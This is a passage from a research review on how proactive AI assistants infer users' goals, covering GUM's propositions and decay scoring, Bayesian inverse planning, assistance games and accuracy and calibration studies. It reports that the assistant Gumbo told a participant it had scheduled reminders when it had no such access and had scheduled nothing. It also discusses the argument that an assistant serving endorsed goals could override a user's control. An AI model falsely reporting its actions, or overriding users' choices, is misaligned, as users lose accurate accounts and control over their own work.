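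**Retrieve.** New propositions often overlap with old ones, so GUM searches its store for related ones. Each observation produces several propositions and can lead to hundreds of searches, so GUM uses BM25, a fast, standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. GUM then adjusts the rankings for age, as explained below, and lowers the rank of propositions that closely resemble ones it has already picked, to avoid repetition. A language model then sorts the results into identical, similar and unrelated.

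BM25 matches words, so if a new proposition mentions a "chart" and an old one a "graph", the search may miss the old one and not pass it to the language model. Shaikh and colleagues say that developers could easily replace BM25 with a search based on meaning. GUM's *Core API Reference* lists three as the default number of propositions that a query returns in the released package.

In the revise step, when the search finds a similar proposition, the language model receives the old and new versions with their evidence, explanations and scores, and writes a replacement. In the paper's example, the model combines the proposition about viewing recipes while writing with "User messaged ice cream recipes to colleague during a meeting", both at confidence 6. It replaces them with "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", at confidence 10.

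GUM went from two claims rated 6 to a claim that goes further than either, and rated it 10, the top of the scale. That looks too confident. In the spreadsheet example, one piece of evidence raised the chart's probability from 0.2 to 0.60, and a second, equally strong and independent, would raise it to 0.90. Sending a colleague a recipe during a meeting may be a distraction, or it may be a reply to someone who asked for one.

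Revision can also lower confidence, especially when new evidence contradicts an old proposition. If the woman's next message is "Here's the Q2 file you asked for", GUM should lower its confidence that she was looking for a chart. It keeps propositions whose confidence has dropped to zero so the user can still see them, but leaves them out of search results by default. Revision depends heavily on retrieval. When Shaikh and colleagues removed retrieval and gave the model only a window of past propositions, its confidence scores became much less well calibrated.

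### A decay score that runs in two directions

GUM gives every proposition a decay score, since "User is eating ice cream" will be out of date much sooner than "User is a Ph.D. student". When it searches, it multiplies each proposition's relevance by a factor that shrinks with age:

adjusted relevance = relevance × exp(−decay × 2 × age in days)

In this formula, a higher decay score makes a proposition fade faster. But the paper's explanation of the score has it the other way round. It gives "Author is a Ph.D. student" a factor of 1.0 and describes it as decaying slowly, while "Author is debugging a memory leak" gets 0.6 and counts as transient. Putting those numbers into the formula produces the wrong result:

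| Proposition | Decay score | Share of relevance left after one day | After one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author is a Ph.D. student | 1.0 | 14% | 0.00008% |
| Author is debugging a memory leak | 0.6 | 30% | 0.02% |

The doctorate fades faster than the bug.

Other parts of the paper also disagree on whether a high decay score means that something fades quickly or lasts. In the ice cream revision, the two original propositions have decay scores of 4 and 2, and the lasting habit that replaces them has a score of 1, which fits the formula. But when the assistant built on GUM rates its suggestions, a decay of 10 means that a suggestion "remains useful long-term". The later *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026), which infers people's life goals from their computer use, also has its model give a decay score from 1 to 10, defined as how long something remains meaningful. Using that prompt with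 GUM's formula would push the most durable facts down the ranking fastest.

The formula works as intended only if a high score means "goes out of date quickly", so a developer should make the prompt ask for that. The scale also matters, because the paper describes decay as running from 0 to 1 in one place and from 1 to 10 in another. With a score of 4, a proposition keeps 45% of its relevance after one day if the software first divides the score by 10, and 0.03% if it doesn't.

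Even with the direction and scale corrected, the formula heavily discounts old propositions. At a decay score of 0.1, a proposition keeps 82% of its relevance after a day and 25% after a week, but only about 0.000002% after 90 days. A proposition GUM recorded last quarter about the woman's charts would rank below almost any newer one that shared a word with the query. This works poorly for quarterly reports, which are about 90 days apart. GUM's query function can leave out the adjustment, and for recurring work it probably should.

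GUM and Lumière also treat age differently. In Lumière, old evidence loses its influence on the probability of a goal. In GUM, age affects only how easily a search finds a proposition. The proposition's confidence stays the same until a revision changes it, so GUM could still give "User wants a chart like last quarter's" a confidence of 0.6 a month after she sent off the report.

### How the two methods compare

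| | Lumière | GUM |
|---|---|---|
| Range of goals | About 40 kinds of problem in Excel | Anything a language model can put into words |
| Source of the probabilities | Experts' estimates, combined by Bayes' rule | Scores that a language model writes when asked |
| What a person can inspect | Every variable, number and step of the calculation | The proposition, the explanation and the linked observations |
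| Typical errors | A missing goal, a bad estimate, evidence counted twice | Too much read into thin evidence, unrelated facts joined together |

The biggest weakness of a fixed list is that the real goal may not be on it. Perhaps a colleague asked the woman for last quarter's file, and her search has nothing to do with the spreadsheet. The three-goal calculation can't represent this, so it divides all the probability among three wrong answers and gives the chart 0.75. Suppose the designers add "find a file for someone" with a prior of 0.1 and scale the other priors down to make room. Under this goal, they give the pause over the menu a likelihood of 0.1 and the mail search a likelihood of 0.9. The chart now ends at 0.65 and the new goal at 0.14. These estimates are better, but someone had to anticipate the colleague's request. A language model could suggest this explanation without anyone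 having planned for it, particularly if its input also included the colleague's message.

Lumière's goal probabilities must add up to 1, so a higher probability for one goal leaves less for the others. GUM scores each proposition separately, which suits real life in some ways because people often have several goals at once. But this means that "User wants a chart" and "User only wants to check an old total" can both have a confidence of 0.8, although at most one of them is true. The scoring also allows a higher confidence that the user wants a chart like last quarter's than that she wants a chart at all, even though the first implies the second. A developer would have to add a separate check to catch such contradictions.

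GUM is easier than Lumière for an ordinary user to inspect, but not necessarily for a developer. A developer can trace a wrong answer in Lumière to a particular number and change it. An ordinary user would get little from a table of conditional probabilities, but can read "User wants a chart like last quarter's" and see at once whether it is true. GUM's *Models API Reference* shows that the software stores each proposition with an explanation, a confidence score and links to the underlying observations, so a user can see what GUM inferred and from which evidence. The explanation is only text that the model wrote, though, and editing it wouldn't necessarily change the next guess.

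GUM and Lumière also make different kinds of mistakes. When Shaikh and colleagues had people judge propositions GUM drew from their own email, about three quarters were right. Some of the wrong ones treated a single hobby or recent purchase as a large part of someone's life. One participant's GUM took a phishing email as evidence of their interests, with fairly high confidence. GUM also occasionally connected two unrelated propositions or invented applications that weren't on the user's computer. Lumière could not have invented an application because it had no way to express one.

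For a narrow job with a stable set of goals and plenty of records for estimating probabilities, the Bayesian calculation is still the better choice. It needs almost no computing power, and its errors are easy to trace. A general assistant can't rely on it alone, because nobody can list in advance everything a person might do on a computer.

### Satori's middle course

Designers can also decide in advance what kinds of thing an assistant infers and let AI models fill in the details. *Satori* (Li, Turakhia and colleagues, 2025) does this for an augmented reality headset that guides people through everyday physical tasks. It uses beliefs, desires and intentions, a long-standing framework for explaining human behaviour. The desire is the overall goal, such as making coffee, and the intention is the next step, such as grinding the beans. For the woman with the report, the desire might be to add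 a chart and the intention to choose its type.

Satori roughly approximates the user's beliefs using the scene, the objects in view or in the user's hands, and the steps already completed. What the user believes can differ from what is in front of them. For example, someone may think the coffee filters are in the cupboard when they are on the table. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a headset can't model beliefs precisely.

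A vision model infers the overall goal from the headset's camera images. Satori then finds the closest match in a database of tasks, which supplies detailed steps. To predict the next step, a model breaks the task down, proposes several likely actions, and rules out any that need objects the user doesn't have. The database narrows the guesses much as Lumière's list did, but the model can recognize a kitchen without anyone having specified probabilities for the objects in it.

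In early household tests, the model identified the right goal 85% of the time. Li and colleagues decided this wasn't accurate enough to start giving instructions unprompted, so Satori asks the user to confirm the task first. The final version identified every goal correctly in two sets of video recordings, but it was less accurate at predicting next steps. On one of the sets, a public collection of everyday tasks called GTEA, those predictions had a precision of 78% and a recall of 63%. Its F1 score fell from 0.70 to 0.49 when it had to predict three seconds further ahead. The perfect score for goals came from a relatively easy test, since telling coffee-making from flower-arranging is much easier than working out why someone has opened a menu.

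### What came after GUM

Coco, a desktop assistant by Shao and colleagues, is GUM's most direct successor. It writes propositions using GUM's method, but bases them on its own short notes about the user's activity, each of which already includes a guess at the immediate goal. Coco links every proposition to the notes that support it and updates those links when it revises the proposition. To decide whether to offer help, it retrieves a fixed number of the most recent notes and the same number of the most relevant propositions. This handles age more simply than GUM's formula does. The notes cover the last few minutes, and a three-month-old proposition about the woman's charts can still be retrieved if it is relevant.

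Shao and colleagues also tested this kind of memory on questions about long conversations. On the longest test, it raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 38% to 83%. But on a test whose conversations fit into the model's input, the model scored 90% with the full text and 75% with Coco's memory. Condensing a record into propositions loses information, so it helps only when the record is too long for the model to read whole.

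Other researchers have added more structure between the clicks and the goal. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* groups small operations into actions and actions into goals, and uses people's feedback to avoid goals they have rejected. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) builds a model of each task that pairs objectives with the procedures for reaching them. It finds the boundaries between actions by working backwards through the record, because only later events confirm that an action is complete. For instance, it is clear that the woman has finished inserting her chart only once she goes on to something else. This is sensible for analysing a finished session, but an assistant that has to speak while she is still looking at the menu doesn't have those later events.

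*Behavior Latticing* (2026) tries to infer the motivations behind people's actions and compares its system with GUM. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) applies GUM's design to people's chat histories and shows them the resulting propositions, sorted into six categories: goals, identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour patterns and relationships. An assistant that only needs to help with a chart has little use for most of these.

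Two other projects try to give the probabilities a sounder basis. *MindZero* (2026) starts from Bayesian inverse planning, which infers goals by asking what a person with each goal would do. The full calculation is often impractical because there are endless possible goals, so *MindZero* trains a model to produce likely goals and their probabilities directly. *SERUM* (2026) uses a vision model to label the actions and intentions in video, then counts how often each one follows another. If the woman chose a chart on seven of the last ten occasions when she opened the Insert menu, the probability would be 0.7, and she could check the count. But this probability depends only on the current step, so it would be the same whether or not she had just selected two columns.

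SERUM's researchers could test these probabilities by fitting the model to the first 60% of each video and having it predict the user's next actions in the rest. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) also scores its predictions against what people did next. A prediction of the woman's next click can be checked against the record within seconds. But no later entry states her goal, so a system could predict every click correctly and still be wrong about why she wanted the chart.

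## Telling what a person does from what they want

People sometimes act against their own wishes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program that predicts the person will smoke tomorrow will usually be right, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the person values smoking.

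To infer what a person wants from what they do, an assistant has to assume something about how the two are connected. Inverse planning assumes that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals, and uses Bayes' rule to estimate which goals are likely given their actions.

### The Boltzmann model

Lumière's experts had to estimate how likely each action was under each goal. Inverse planning calculates these probabilities from how useful each action would be, usually with the Boltzmann model:

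P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of this action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the values measure how well each action serves the goal. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) calls β (beta) a rationality parameter. When β is 0, the person picks actions at random, and as β grows, she picks the best one more often.

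Suppose the woman wants either a chart or a total of her figures, and the assistant assigns each a prior probability of 50%. She can open the Insert menu, which has a value of 1 if she wants a chart and 0 if she wants a total, or the Formulas menu, which has the opposite values. She opens the Insert menu. If β is 1, she would do this with probability 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or 0.73, if she wanted a chart, and with probability 0.27 if she wanted a total. Because the priors are equal, Bayes' rule gives a 73% probability that she wants a chart.

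| β | Opens Insert menu if making a chart | Opens Insert menu if adding up | Confidence that she wants a chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% |

She did the same thing in all three rows, so the difference in confidence comes entirely from the developer's assumption about how rational she is. An assistant that speaks only when its confidence is above 80% would offer the chart only in the last row.

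A developer can estimate β from times when the user's goal is known. If a user opens the Insert menu first about 73 out of every 100 times she says she is making a chart, β is about 1. But the estimate might not hold for other tasks, since someone who makes charts every week may not know how to write a formula.

A higher β also doesn't help the assistant distinguish two goals that call for the same action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) works out how far a single action can raise confidence in such cases. Suppose the woman can find last quarter's chart colours only in her mail, but could check an old total equally well in her mail or in a shared folder. The assistant starts with a 25% probability that she wants the colours and 75% that she wants the total. Even if she is perfectly rational, seeing her search her mail raises the probability that she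 wants the colours to only 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 40%.

The model's assumption that mistakes are random slips causes more trouble in practice. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) points out that the model accounts for mistakes in individual actions but not for mistaken plans. If the woman wrongly believes that the chart command is in the Formulas menu, she may open that menu three times. With β at 3 and each visit counted as separate evidence, the assistant calculates a 99.99% probability that she wants to add up her figures. With β at 1, the probability is still 95%.

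*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as planning a few steps, acting, and then planning again. Someone who plans this way will sometimes reach a dead end and turn back, so the software can recognize a goal from a failed attempt. The method did better than earlier ones on both efficient and unsuccessful behaviour. But it needs a formal description of what each action does, which is feasible for a puzzle but much harder for everything a person can do on a computer.

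It also helps if the software can generate new candidate goals while it observes the person. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a program that suggests goals based on what has just happened and checks them with inverse planning. In one example, a person is spelling a word with lettered blocks. When she puts "i" on "n", the program proposes "pink", but when she then puts "t" on "p", it has to revise its guess. A desktop assistant could similarly use a language model to suggest goals and a calculation to test them against the user's clicks.

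### Why more recordings don't settle the question

Developers might hope to avoid assumptions about rationality by collecting more data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this can't work. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which scores how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of her skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many combinations produce the same behaviour:

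| What she values | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|
| A finished report with a clear chart | Sensibly, with some slips and delays |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that takes no account of values |
| Each click she makes, for its own sake | Perfectly |
| The report never being finished | By doing whatever serves the opposite of what she values |

All four rows predict the same clicks, past and future. Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a strange enough planner. The proof assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so another year of screenshots would not show which row is right.

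When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a combination's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out. Any combination that fits must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. The second and third rows add almost nothing to that description. The fourth is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the sign of her values and then reverses it again in the planner. Simplicity therefore can't be used to distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

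Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible first row is *more* complicated than the second and third, because it has to specify her biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The rest of their argument holds without this conjecture.

Any developer would reject the fourth row, but they would do so because of what they already believe about people, not because of anything in the recordings. The same is true in more ordinary cases, where the right belief is less obvious. Suppose the woman opens a news site every time she reaches the difficult part of the report. She may want a break, or she may be putting off work she would much rather finish. More recordings will show how often she does this and for how long, but they can't by themselves show which explanation is right.

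### Assumptions, other evidence and questions

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which values people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

Evans and colleagues built one such assumption into their software by allowing for hyperbolic discounting, in which the appeal of a reward drops steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. Someone like this may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In their test, a simulated person walks through a small town looking for something to eat and chooses a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A standard model infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as a random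 error. The model that allows for temptation gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café, since on one of the doughnut trips she could have set out for the café and given in as she passed the shop.

That is not much better than chance, and the number changes with how much random behaviour the model expects. Still, the result shows that a reasonable assumption can reverse the conclusion. Human judges also tended to attribute such detours to temptation, although in that experiment they had seen the person choose the café before.

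Language models learn assumptions of this kind from their training text, which is full of people explaining and judging each other's behaviour. A system such as GUM is therefore unlikely to propose that someone hopes never to finish her report. But nobody chose these assumptions individually, and a developer can't look them up and correct them the way they could correct a value of β.

A second approach is to use evidence besides the behaviour in question. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) proposes learning a person's biases from tasks where the goal is already known, then using them to infer goals elsewhere. If the woman has asked in writing for a chart ten times and looked in the wrong menu first on eight of those occasions, the assistant can stop treating her opening that menu as a sign that she wants a total. This works only if she makes the same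 kinds of mistake on both sets of tasks.

If the assistant knows about a person's bias, the bias can even help it infer what the person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so her route doesn't show her preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one is larger.

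A system can also learn what matters to people by asking them about themselves. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* tested this with Tempo, a system that inferred long-term goals from a week of screenshots for each of 14 people. One version also received their answers to twelve questions about their roles, routines, stresses and priorities. Participants gave positive accuracy ratings to about 80% of the inferred goals with or without the answers, but the share they agreed reflected their priorities rose from 73% without the answers to 87% with them.

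Tempo also made errors because it sometimes gave too much weight to participants' self-descriptions. One participant had to point out that they were not becoming a software engineer. Being recorded also changed how some participants behaved. One worked harder than usual and another blocked WhatsApp, so Tempo's data partly reflected how they wanted to appear.

The most direct approach is to ask what the person wants now. Patel, Prakash and Chernova (2023), in *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance*, measured how much this helped SLaTe-PRO, their system for household robots. SLaTe-PRO was trained on 60 days of routines in each of three simulated households, then predicted which objects the resident would move in the next half hour. Before each prediction, it could ask one question, such as whether the person would have cereal for breakfast. It asked only when the expected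 reduction in uncertainty exceeded a set threshold, about 18% of the time.

| | F1 without questions | F1 with questions |
|---|---|---|
| All object movements | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Objects used at irregular times | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Asking questions helped only a little, even under ideal conditions in which software answered every question correctly and there was no real resident to annoy. Knowing what the person was currently doing helped more, since SLaTe-PRO scored only 0.52 without that information. Questions were most useful where routine predicted behavior poorly, and a desktop assistant should probably use them there too.

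SLaTe-PRO also sometimes misinterpreted the answers. When a resident said no to cereal, it could predict oatmeal even though the person wasn't having breakfast. Similarly, if the woman says she doesn't want a chart, an assistant may start formatting her figures when she is only looking for a file a colleague needs.

People can also be wrong about their own preferences. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared the choices people made with the reasons they gave for wanting help. Participants ranked urgency first, but it had almost no relationship with their choices. The effort a task required was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.597. One of Tempo's participants could tell that an inferred goal was wrong but couldn't supply the right one, and wanted the software to suggest a few to choose from. A specific question, such as "Do you want the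 colours from last quarter's chart?", is therefore probably better than an open one, such as "When would you like help?"

### Assistance games

Developers usually have to add question-asking to an assistant as a separate feature. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an assistance game in which a robot has a reason to ask without such a feature. The human and the robot receive the same payoff, which depends on what the human values. She knows what she values, but the robot has only probabilities, which it updates by watching her. If she wants coffee, the robot aims for her to have coffee rather than wanting coffee for itself.

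Suppose inserting the right chart is worth 1 to the woman, and inserting one she has to delete is worth −2. At 73% confidence, inserting the chart without asking is worth 0.73 − 0.27 × 2 = 0.19 on average. Asking first and inserting it only if she agrees is worth 0.73, but interrupting her reduces that value. Asking is therefore better unless the interruption reduces it by more than 0.54. At 95% confidence this limit falls to about 0.1, so the developer's choice of β can determine whether the assistant asks.

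Uncertainty also gives the assistant a reason to defer. If the woman closes the panel, she probably knows something about her goal that the assistant doesn't, so it should lower its confidence and stop. An assistant already certain of her goal would learn nothing from this and have no reason to stop.

The game also gives the human a reason to teach. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person makes two office items while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that sees this learns only that she prefers paperclips, and if it began by treating every preference as equally likely, it makes 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 but shows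 the robot that she has little preference, and it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The woman with the spreadsheet can't teach her assistant this way if she never sees what it has inferred.

A robot that ignores the possibility that a person is teaching it can become impossible to correct. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's test, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes. The person wants the first shape, which needs a block at the side next. The second could continue at the side or on top. If the robot initially assigns a probability of more than two-thirds to her wanting the second shape, she cannot stop it from building that shape. It adds a block on top if she puts one at the side, and at the side if she puts one on top. Their solution is a robot that assumes she chooses moves to show which shape she wants. Someone who wanted the second shape could have made that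 clear by building upwards, so the robot takes a block at the side as a sign that she wants the first.

Larger assistance games generally can't be solved exactly. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to approximate the solution for building houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. When paired with a simulated human, the assistant reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158, and the pair completed more of the house. It also helped real players, who rated it nearly as highly as an expert human assistant. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke a single block, it inferred the right height and removed the rest of the extra blocks.

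This is good evidence that the approach can work on a large scale, but every goal was a house, and the software could score each block as right or wrong during training. The assistant also depends on an accurate model of how people behave, so assistance games still need the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. Ordinary office work breaks several of the game's other assumptions too:

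| The basic game assumes | In the spreadsheet example |
|---|---|
| There is one person to help | Her manager wants the company's standard chart, and she wants a clearer one |
| She knows her goal | She is looking at the old report to decide what she wants |
| The goal stays the same | She decides over lunch that a table would be better |
| She knows the assistant's starting probabilities | She has no idea how likely it thought a chart was |
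| Each player sees what the other does | The assistant misses her phone call, and she doesn't see it revise her user model |
| Both receive the same payoff | The company that makes the assistant may profit from heavier use |

The basic assistance game assumes that the assistant serves one person, whose goal is fixed from the start. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) shows that when a robot serves several people who want different things, some of them can gain by misleading it about their preferences. An assistant can also change a person's goal through its own advice.

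The second assumption is the most serious problem for a personal assistant. Asking the user a question can reveal a goal she already has. If she hasn't decided what she wants, she may make up an answer on the spot, and she could give a different one an hour later.

### Observed and endorsed goals

When a woman opens the news instead of finishing her report, her observed goal is to read the news. Her endorsed goal, the one she would stand by if she thought about it, may be to finish the report. Economists make a similar distinction between revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, and stated preferences. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone who is learning a subject but keeps asking for direct answers, and leaves open which preference a system should follow.

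An assistant that learns only from behaviour will tend to make procrastination easier. It could learn to offer to open a news site whenever the user slows down, and she might well accept every time. Following the goal she endorses is also difficult, because people's preferences can reverse as a temptation gets closer. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says that these reversals frustrate attempts to learn a person's "true" objective. It suggests that an AI with a duty to act in someone's interests might help as an adviser by correcting such inconsistencies.

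*Behavior Latticing* tested suggestions based on people's inferred motivations. Its assistant, Dawn, might infer that a student who gives her homework to a chatbot also wants to learn the subject, and suggest setting aside time for study. Twelve people rated 140 proposed actions from 1 to 7. Dawn's suggestions averaged 4.60 for meeting their underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for suggestions based only on the task. Both kinds averaged 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

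But Dawn also told one participant that cooking with friends was getting in the way of his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time, but did not think this was a problem. An assistant can observe that two activities compete, but deciding which should give way is a value judgement, which Dawn got wrong here.

The assistant in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this difficulty by first asking users what they intend to do. It asks a couple of clarifying questions, then compares the screen with the stated intention every two seconds. If the two don't match, it shows a gentle reminder that the user can dismiss. It can therefore treat the same YouTube page as work for someone studying from lectures and as a distraction for someone writing a report.

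In a three-week trial with 22 people, participants spent an estimated 10.4% of their time off task with the assistant, compared with 16.6% with simple reminders. A language model made those estimates, so they may reflect some of the assistant's errors about what counts as a distraction. The participants' own ratings of how well they had kept to their intentions improved less, from 4.23 to 4.44. Some participants found the notifications a burden.

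Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot whose only aim is to satisfy a person's endorsed goals "would take control away from an irrational human". If the robot believes that she pursues those goals badly, it can do better by overriding her. Their mathematics has no term for her interest in running her own life, so a developer has to protect that separately.

An assistant should therefore treat a habit as a lapse only when the user has given it a reason to, preferably by stating in her own words what she wants from the task at hand. If the woman writes "finish the report by noon", a reminder when she opens the news at eleven serves a goal she has chosen, and she can still ignore it. If she has written nothing, the assistant can offer the chart when she returns to the spreadsheet, but it has no good reason to assume she should have stayed there.

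## Measuring how often the guesses are right

Suppose the assistant guesses that a woman working on a quarterly report wants a chart like last quarter's. To score that guess, a researcher has to know what she actually wanted, which screenshots don't show. Every accuracy figure for these systems therefore depends on another source of information about what users wanted.

### Where the answer key comes from

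The most direct method is to ask the user. Only she can confirm that she wanted the old chart's colours rather than an old total. But she can only rate guesses she sees, so if the assistant stays silent when she needs help, her ratings won't record the miss. They can therefore establish precision but not recall. Ratings collected during normal use are also selective. If she presses "not helpful" only when an offer irritates her, the log will leave out the useless offers she ignored. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that researchers who use such feedback need a model of which outcomes it covers.

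Researchers can check a guess about a user's goal by waiting to see what she does next. If the assistant guesses that she wants to add a chart and she inserts one two minutes later, the guess was probably right. This takes little effort, and *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* used it on 1,800 hours of screen time from 20 people, who didn't have to label anything. But inserting the chart doesn't show that she would have welcomed help with it, and an earlier suggestion from the assistant may have prompted her to insert it. And if she wants a chart but gives up because she can't find the command, the correct guess won't be counted as right.

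Outside annotators can judge thousands of guesses by the same rules, but they can only say what seems likely from the evidence they have. Three annotators who don't know that a colleague phoned the user to ask for an old file might all agree that she wants a chart. Agreement between judges can't reveal a bias they share, as *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* also notes.

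A simulated user is an AI model playing a person. Researchers assign its goal, so they know exactly what the assistant should infer, and the assistant can make any number of bad offers without annoying anyone. But the simulation can't show that real people have such goals or would react to an offer the same way.

The meaning of an accuracy score also depends on whether it measures how well the assistant identifies the goal, chooses when to help, or does the task. An assistant could offer to make the right kind of chart at the right moment and still plot the wrong columns.

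### GUM's studies with real people

To test GUM, Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people export their last 200 emails, which GUM processed in order. Each person then marked ten of GUM's propositions, chosen to cover different times and levels of confidence, as true or false. They judged 76% correct, plus or minus about 6 percentage points.

Simpler versions of GUM were about as accurate. One that couldn't search its older propositions was 73% accurate, and another that wrote propositions from each email alone and never revised them was 74% accurate. The differences were not statistically significant. But participants preferred the full version's propositions, which won 62% of comparisons, against 46% and 42% for the other two.

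Accuracy is a weak test here because a system can score well by making safe statements. One participant marked as correct the proposition that they were aware of the risks of investing, which is true of most adults. For the woman with the spreadsheet, "User works with figures" would count as correct, but it wouldn't help the system decide what to offer her.

The second study used screenshots from five people's computers over five days. GUM only observed on the first day. Over the next four days, Gumbo, the assistant built on GUM, also made suggestions. Participants judged 79% of the sampled propositions correct, plus or minus 7 points. An ethics board had limited the study to five people, and all of them knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, so the result may not hold for other users.

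Participants rated 25% of Gumbo's suggestions as strong or excellent (6 or 7 on a 7-point scale). For one person who was moving house, Gumbo worked backwards from the move-in date to produce a schedule and found moving services within the budget. About 21% of suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. It told one participant that it had scheduled reminders so he could discreetly watch a college sports game at work, but it had no access to the notification system and had scheduled nothing.

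Some of Gumbo's other suggestions came too late, when people were just finishing the task or had already done it. Gumbo had the goal right, so a test that scored only the goal would have counted these suggestions as successes. Another suggestion was useful despite its poor content. Gumbo wrote an outline linking a podcast to one participant's research. The participant called the links "total garbage" but finally listened to the podcast and then worked for hours.

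### Is GUM well calibrated?

Shaikh and colleagues describe GUM as well calibrated in both studies. Their evidence is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. If GUM gives "User wants a chart" a confidence of 0.6, it scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the user wants one and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if the user doesn't.

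GUM scored 0.17 on email and 0.28 on screenshots. For comparison, if 76% of propositions were true, a system that gave every one a confidence of 0.76 would score 0.76 × 0.24² + 0.24 × 0.76² = 0.18.

| | Email study | Screen study |
|---|---|---|
| Propositions judged correct | 76% | 79% |
| GUM's Brier score | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Score for always stating the average accuracy | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Score for always stating 100% | 0.24 | 0.21 |
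| Score for always stating 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On email, GUM scored only slightly better than a constant guess, and the difference was well within its margin of error of 0.03. Its confidence scores were somewhat informative, since participants judged every proposition that had the top score to be correct. The version that couldn't search older propositions did much worse, at 0.36.

On screenshots, GUM did worse than all three constant confidence levels. Always stating the average accuracy requires knowing it in advance, but always stating 50% requires no prior knowledge. The claim that GUM is well calibrated isn't supported by the results of the screen study, which is the closest to how people would use an assistant.

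The Brier score also gives a lower limit for the calibration error. It equals the calibration error, minus a term for how differently true and false propositions are scored, plus the Brier score from always stating the average. The subtracted term can't be negative, so GUM's calibration error on screenshots was at least 0.28 − 0.17 = 0.11. This is a squared quantity, with a square root of about 0.33, so a typical confidence score was off by about a third of the whole scale or more.

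According to Shaikh and colleagues, the error came from underconfidence. They prefer this to overconfidence because users will lose trust in an assistant that is confident in wrong guesses about them. But underconfidence can also keep an assistant from offering help. A system that was right 79% of the time but always gave its confidence as 0.45 would also have a Brier score of about 0.28, and it would never make an offer if the threshold were 0.6. A developer could correct this by having users mark a sample of propositions as true or false. If 80% of those with a confidence of 0.4 turn out to be true, the software should treat 0.4 as 0.8.

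### Naming the goal

GUM's participants judged statements that the system had chosen to make. A harder test is to fix the goal first and see whether a model can name it. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) does this for smart glasses with a test called WAGIBench. Wearing camera glasses, 348 people acted out 165 scripts, producing 3,477 recordings that total 29 hours. In one script, the wearer puts an object in the recycling bin and has another item in front of them, and the goal is to look up whether that second item is recyclable. The models also received AI-generated contents for seven apps, such as a calendar and messages.

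In the multiple-choice version, a model picks the goal from four options. When the wrong options resembled the right one, people chose correctly 93% of the time and the best model 84%. When the wrong options were less similar, the figures were 97% and 91%. The comparison with people covers the clearer cases, because its 584 questions came from recordings where annotators had agreed closely and where sight and sound were enough to identify the goal.

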